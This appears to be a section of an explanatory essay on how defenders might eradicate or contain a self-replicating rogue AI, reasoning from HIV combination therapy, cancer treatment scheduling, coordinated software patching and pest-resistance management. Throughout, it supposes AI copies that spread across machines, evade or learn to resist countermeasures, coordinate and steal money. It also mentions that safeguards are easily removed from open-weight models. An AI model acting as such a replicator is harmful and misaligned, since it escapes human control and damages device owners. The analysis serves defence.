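The United States and China would also have to believe each other. China would deny responsibility for an attack whether a rogue AI or its own military had carried it out, so the United States could learn little from a denial alone. OpenAI and Hugging Face settled the same question in a day by comparing stolen credentials and server addresses. The two governments would have to show each other similar records from their own networks, which they normally keep secret.

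## Combined, two-stage and containment strategies

If the United States and China needed weeks to compare their records, they could hardly launch an all-out strike on the same day. They would still have options besides tightening measures month by month. Doctors and farmers, who have long fought populations that adapt to drugs and pesticides, sometimes combine measures, use them in sequence or deliberately hold back. Nobody has tried these strategies on a rogue AI, so the evidence comes from patients, crops, software repairs and models.

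### Several measures at once

With the first HIV drugs, resistance evolved in nearly every treated patient within six months, often through a single mutation. Feder, Harper and colleagues (2021) explain in *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* why three drugs together should prevent this. Each drug alone is strong enough to make the virus decline, so a virus that becomes resistant to one keeps declining under the other two and has little time to acquire the next mutation. According to *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV*, doctors choose the three drugs so that a mutation that gives resistance to one gives no protection against the others.

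Suppose each of three measures eliminates all but one in 1,000 copies of a rogue AI, and surviving one measure makes a copy no more likely to survive another. Then one copy in a billion (0.001³) survives all three, so using them together against 100,000 copies would almost certainly leave none.

Now suppose one copy in 10,000 runs on a network where defenders can't apply any of the measures. The other copies survive each measure slightly less often than before, so the overall survival rate for each measure is still one in 1,000. But one copy in 10,000 now survives all three, 100,000 times as many as before, so the same strike leaves about ten copies. Defenders who tested each measure separately would see no difference between the two cases. Adding a fourth measure with the same gap wouldn't help.

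Location is the most obvious shared cause of survival, and stored copies are another. A general ability to find other ways in, like that of the worm in the Toronto experiment, could be a third, because it might get a copy past several measures.

Each measure also has to be strong enough individually, as each HIV drug is. In this invented example, a copy has 1.2 successors per generation when nobody interferes, and each measure cuts that number by either 10% or 30%:

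| | Successors if each measure cuts 10% | Successors if each measure cuts 30% |
|---|---|---|
| All three measures affect the copy | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| The copy evades one | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| The copy evades two | 1.08 | 0.84 |

Both combinations make the original population shrink. But under the weaker one, a copy that evades one measure starts a lineage that averages about 36 copies before it dies out. Any of those copies could evade a second measure, and its descendants would then multiply. Under the stronger combination, the lineage averages only 2.4 copies and would still die out even if one of them evaded a second measure.

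HIV treatment has not worked as well as the theory predicts. Feder and colleagues reanalysed a trial in which 327 patients took three 1990s drugs, and resistance appeared in 79 of them within two years. If the virus had needed three mutations at once, all 79 should have had resistance to all three drugs. Only eight did, while 36 had resistance to two drugs and 35 to one, which was lamivudine in every case. About half of the cases appeared in the second year, so pre-existing resistance cannot explain them all.

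Feder and colleagues suggest that the drugs do not always act together. Drug levels fall between doses or when a patient stops taking the pills, and some drugs penetrate certain tissues poorly. In those periods or tissues, the virus may face only one or two drugs and can adapt one step at a time.

A combined action against a rogue AI could turn into a gradual one in the same way. If cloud companies suspended accounts on Monday but computer owners took three months to install a patch, some copies would face the measures one after another. To prevent this, the measures must overlap nearly everywhere and for long enough. Even then, a copy that could work out all three defences by reasoning would not depend on an unlikely coincidence of mutations, as HIV does.

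### A second strike while the population is small

Some measures cannot be used at the same time. A patient may not survive two harsh drugs at once, and an internet shutdown would cut off any AI that defenders had sent to hunt rogue copies. In extinction therapy, an experimental approach to cancer, doctors shrink the tumour with one treatment, then switch to a different one while the tumour is still small, instead of waiting for it to grow back as they normally would.

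Patil, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing evolutionary rescue in cancer using two-strike therapy*, calculated when to switch. Their model follows cells that are susceptible to both treatments, resistant to one, or resistant to both. The chance of eradicating the tumour is:

P(eradication) = exp[−π(A + B + C)]

- A is the number of cells alive at the switch that resist only the second treatment.
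- B is the number of cells resistant to both treatments that arise before the switch.
- C is the number of cells that become resistant to the second treatment after the switch.
- π is the chance that each of these founds a lasting lineage.

Waiting lowers A, because the first treatment kills those cells, but it raises B, because cells that resist the first treatment are multiplying. The model's default tumour has a million susceptible cells, 100 that resist only the first treatment, 100 that resist only the second, and none that resist both. With the default rates, and ignoring competition between cells to keep the arithmetic simple, the formula gives:

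| Day of the switch | Cells remaining | Chance of eradication |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111,000 | 2% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 82% |
| 7 (about the minimum) | 2,100 | 99% |
| 12 | 12,400 | 93% |
| 18 | 136,000 | 43% |

On day 2, about four cells that resist the second treatment are still alive, and switching then removes the only drug that was killing them. By day 7, almost certainly none remain. The tumour is about the same size on days 4 and 12, but switching on day 12 works better. Patil and colleagues likewise conclude that switching somewhat late is usually better than switching too early, which is useful because doctors may be unable to detect when a tumour is at its smallest.

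By the same arithmetic, giving both treatments from the first day would fail in about 1 in 4,000 cases, compared with 1 in 70 for the best-timed switch. The model leaves out side effects, which are the main reason not to give both at once. Two strikes therefore make sense only when the treatments can't be combined.

Clinical evidence is limited. Patil and colleagues list three small trials, begun between 2020 and 2024, in a childhood muscle cancer, prostate cancer and breast cancer. *Harnessing the extinction vortex against acute lymphoblastic leukemia* argues that leukaemia doctors have used the strategy for decades under another name, by changing drug combinations before resistance can develop. Fewer than 10% of patients treated between 1962 and 1966 had a long-term remission or cure, compared with more than 90% between 2000 and 2017. But new drugs also arrived in those decades, and doctors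 gave several at once, so it is unclear how much the switching contributed to the improvement.

For a rogue AI, the first strike might halt rented processors and the second might clean household devices. The second strike couldn't remove copies on the rented processors. If cloud companies restarted their machines before checking them all, they would make the same mistake as a doctor who switches treatments on day 2. Unlike the doctor, they might be able to continue the first strike during the second by keeping the machines halted.

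Defenders would need the second strike ready before they launched the first, because fast-growing survivors could recover within weeks. The second strike must also differ enough from the first that whatever protected the survivors from the first does not protect them from the second. *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer* notes that moving early has another advantage, because doctors who change drugs before resistance develops can return to the earlier drug later.

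Small populations of cells or animals are fragile partly because they have lost variety, and *Novel evolutionary dynamics of small populations in breast cancer* describes how species that people drove to extinction often broke up into isolated groups first. This part of the theory may not apply to rogue AI. A copy with intact weights loses no ability when other copies are destroyed, unless it needs their help to spread, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model. A small population of self-sufficient copies would have fewer chances to discover a defence, but it wouldn't otherwise be much weaker.

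### Quiet preparation and simultaneous release

A measure puts pressure on a population only once it takes effect, so defenders can spend months building their measures one at a time and release them all on the same day.

Software companies have done this with patches. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system that could let attackers send people to false websites. Engineers from the main suppliers met privately at Microsoft's headquarters in March and released their patches together on 8 July. They hoped to keep the details secret for another month to give everyone time to install the patches, but they leaked after 13 days. More than two weeks after the release, roughly half the people who checked their servers on Kaminsky's website still had vulnerable ones.

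A small group had kept the flaw secret for months and released the patches simultaneously, but it couldn't control when people installed them. Waiting was fairly safe because there was no sign that criminals already knew of the flaw. Copies of a rogue AI, by contrast, would multiply while defenders prepared.

The solution is to prepare before any rogue population exists. Most of this work needn't be secret. Cloud companies can agree in advance on who may order a halt, courts can settle what a warrant covers, and internet providers can practise isolating homes with infected devices. Defenders can rehearse against AI agents in a contained network, since rehearsing against real copies would itself be a weak first measure.

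A plan is much harder to keep secret with many partners. If each organisation has a one-in-1,000 chance per week of leaking it, the chance that none does so over twelve weeks is 82% with 16 organisations and 30% with 100. The copies might also find the plan themselves, just as OpenAI's agents found hundreds of the company's stored secrets in July 2026.

Holding back a finished patch also leaves the machines open to every other attacker who finds the flaw. Preparing quietly is easier to justify for account suspensions and seizures, which protect nobody until defenders use them against a target.

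### Refuges for susceptible pests

Some farmers grow Bt crops, which are engineered to make insect-killing proteins from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. They also plant ordinary crops nearby as a refuge, so that susceptible insects survive.

The strategy depends on the few insects that survive the Bt crop mating with the many susceptible insects from the refuge. Suppose one gene copy in 1,000 confers resistance, and an insect needs two such copies to survive the crop. About one insect in 500 then carries one resistant copy, but only one in a million carries two. Nearly all the survivors' offspring inherit only one resistant copy and die on the crop. Scientific advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency recommended in 1998 that the crop contain 25 times the dose that kills ordinary larvae, and that refuges produce 500 susceptible moths for every resistant one.

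The evidence is mixed but generally supports the theory. Bruce Tabashnik and colleagues reviewed 77 studies in 2013 and found that five of 13 major pest species had evolved resistance, up from one in 2005. Resistance appeared more slowly where refuges were plentiful. The pink bollworm remained susceptible to Bt cotton for more than a decade in Arizona, where farmers planted refuges, but became resistant within ten years in India, where few farmers did.

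Copies of an AI don't mate. A resistant copy passes on its notes and code directly, so its descendants are as resistant as it was, however many susceptible copies surround it. The nearest equivalent to mating, two copies merging their notes, would probably spread a defence instead of diluting it. A refuge of susceptible copies could therefore slow resistant ones only by competing with them for machines.

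Arizona moved away from refuges too. From 2006, an eradication programme released billions of sterile moths from aircraft, so that resistant survivors would mate with them and leave no offspring. The United States declared the pink bollworm eradicated from its cotton-growing regions in 2018.

### Suppressing resistant copies with susceptible ones

Competition between cells can help control a tumour even when the cells don't mate. Kuosmanen and colleagues describe containment strategies, which use just enough treatment to keep a tumour in check and spare susceptible cells so that these hold back the resistant ones. The aim is to avoid competitive release, but the doctor gives up on a cure.

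The best-known version is adaptive therapy for prostate cancer. Jingsong Zhang, Robert Gatenby and colleagues at the Moffitt Cancer Center tested it in men whose cancer had spread and no longer responded to standard hormone treatment. Each man took the drug abiraterone until his level of PSA, a blood protein that roughly tracks tumour size, had fallen by half. He then stopped until his PSA returned to its starting level.

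In their 2022 report, the cancer took a median of 33.5 months to progress in 17 men on this adaptive schedule, compared with 14.3 months in 16 men on continuous treatment. Median survival was 58.5 months, compared with 31.3 months, although the men on the adaptive schedule took no abiraterone 46% of the time.

These differences are large, but the trial did not randomly assign men to the two groups. Men could start the adaptive schedule only if their PSA had already fallen by half, which favours tumours that respond well. The result therefore depends on how closely the comparison patients resembled them. With only 33 men, a few unusual cases could also greatly affect the result. In 2021, Hitesh Mistry criticised the reporting and analysis of the trial's first results. A randomised trial called ANZadapt was designed to compare the two schedules.

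An older and much larger trial gives some reason for caution. Maha Hussain and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 1,535 men with prostate cancer to hormone treatment with or without breaks. Median survival was 5.1 years with breaks and 5.8 years without, but the difference was too uncertain to show which was better. Supporters of adaptive therapy object that all the men first took the drugs for seven months, long enough to kill most of the susceptible cells that should have held back the resistant ones.

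The method works best if resistance makes cells grow more slowly. Blanquart notes that experiments with bacteria have often, but not always, found this effect. Among AI copies, working slowly to avoid detection would greatly slow their spread, whereas keeping a list of spare accounts would hardly slow it.

### Whether tolerating weak copies is acceptable

Containment may not reduce harm even when it works as intended. Suppose 10,000 machines can host a rogue AI, and ten copies resist every available measure. Resistant copies double every two weeks when all the other machines are free, and their growth rate falls in proportion to the share of machines occupied. Defenders can either remove all the susceptible copies or keep enough of them that susceptible and resistant copies together occupy about 9,000 machines.

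If the defenders remove the susceptible copies, the resistant ones reach 5,000 after about 20 weeks. If they keep the 9,000, only a tenth of the machines are free, so the resistant copies double every 20 weeks and take about 180 weeks to reach 5,000. Containment delays that point by about three years, but the defenders tolerate 9,000 copies throughout, a total of about 1.6 million copy-weeks. Removal also leads to a total of about 1.6 million after 180 weeks, because the resistant copies fill nearly all 10,000 machines within a year.

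If every copy does equal harm, containment therefore leads to more damage than the alternative for most of those three years and matches it only at the end. Containment is worthwhile if the susceptible copies are much less harmful than the resistant ones, or if defenders use the time to develop a measure that works on both. Cancer is different because a stable tumour may cause few symptoms for years, while a large resistant one kills.

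Containment is a worse option if copies can learn to resist. Suppose each susceptible copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance per week of working out how. Among 9,000 copies, one should succeed in the first week or two. If that copy can pass on what it learned only to its own descendants, the resistant copies reach 5,000 after about 140 weeks instead of 180. If it can send instructions to all the other copies, which cancer cells cannot do, containment fails almost immediately.

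Tolerating rogue copies also differs from tolerating a tumour in who bears the harm. The men in the prostate trial agreed to live with their tumours because they hoped to live longer. People whose machines hosted the tolerated copies, or whose money those copies stole, would probably not have agreed to the arrangement. Deliberately sparing copies could be defensible if they were nearly harmless, isolated from one another and easy to remove, and if the alternative was clearly worse. Copies that learn, communicate and cause serious harm meet none of those conditions. Defenders who try to remove every copy and fail are in a different position, since they may have no choice.

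### Hardening systems for a long coexistence

In October 2026, Anthropic advised hardening systems against replicators and preparing for some to persist, which does not involve sparing any. The company's researchers, Zhou and Freeman, point out that an AI worm could carry its weights or download them again from a public site. Either way, several gigabytes would arrive at the new machine. According to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, internet providers could therefore look for downloads of that size to streaming boxes, and manufacturers could ship devices with safer settings.

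Hardening denies machines to susceptible and resistant copies alike, provided that they need the same flaws. A simple model shows how much this could achieve. If V machines are vulnerable, each copy adds β copies a week when all of them are free, and a fraction μ of copies disappear each week, the population settles at:

N = V(1 − μ/β)

If V is one million, β is 0.3 and μ is 0.1, the population settles at about 667,000 copies. If owners secure half of the vulnerable machines, copies that search at random find new hosts half as often, so β also halves, to 0.15. The population then falls to about 167,000, a quarter of its former size. Once owners have secured two thirds of the machines, β is no larger than μ and the population dies out, even though 333,000 machines are still vulnerable. Copies that learned to exploit new flaws would raise V again.

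Hardening machines matters more because models with public weights are difficult to make safe. Chris Canal told Engadget that nobody has a robust way to build safeguards into such a model that would stop it from acting as a worm. In tests by Canal's company and the research group FAR.AI, almost any published method of removing safeguards worked.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, rejects the premise that a runaway AI could be unstoppable, telling Scripps News, "Turn the power off and it goes away." Cutting the power would stop the AI on any single machine, but defenders would have to know which machines to turn off.

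Schneier's other objection is stronger. Asking device makers and internet providers to do the hardening lets AI developers avoid responsibility, and Schneier would make companies liable for the harm their products cause. Liability would also give device makers a reason to secure their products. Many cheap devices never receive patches, so the only fix is to replace them. If owners replaced 15% of the remaining vulnerable devices with safe ones each year, replacing two thirds of the original total would take about seven years, or longer if shops kept selling insecure ones.
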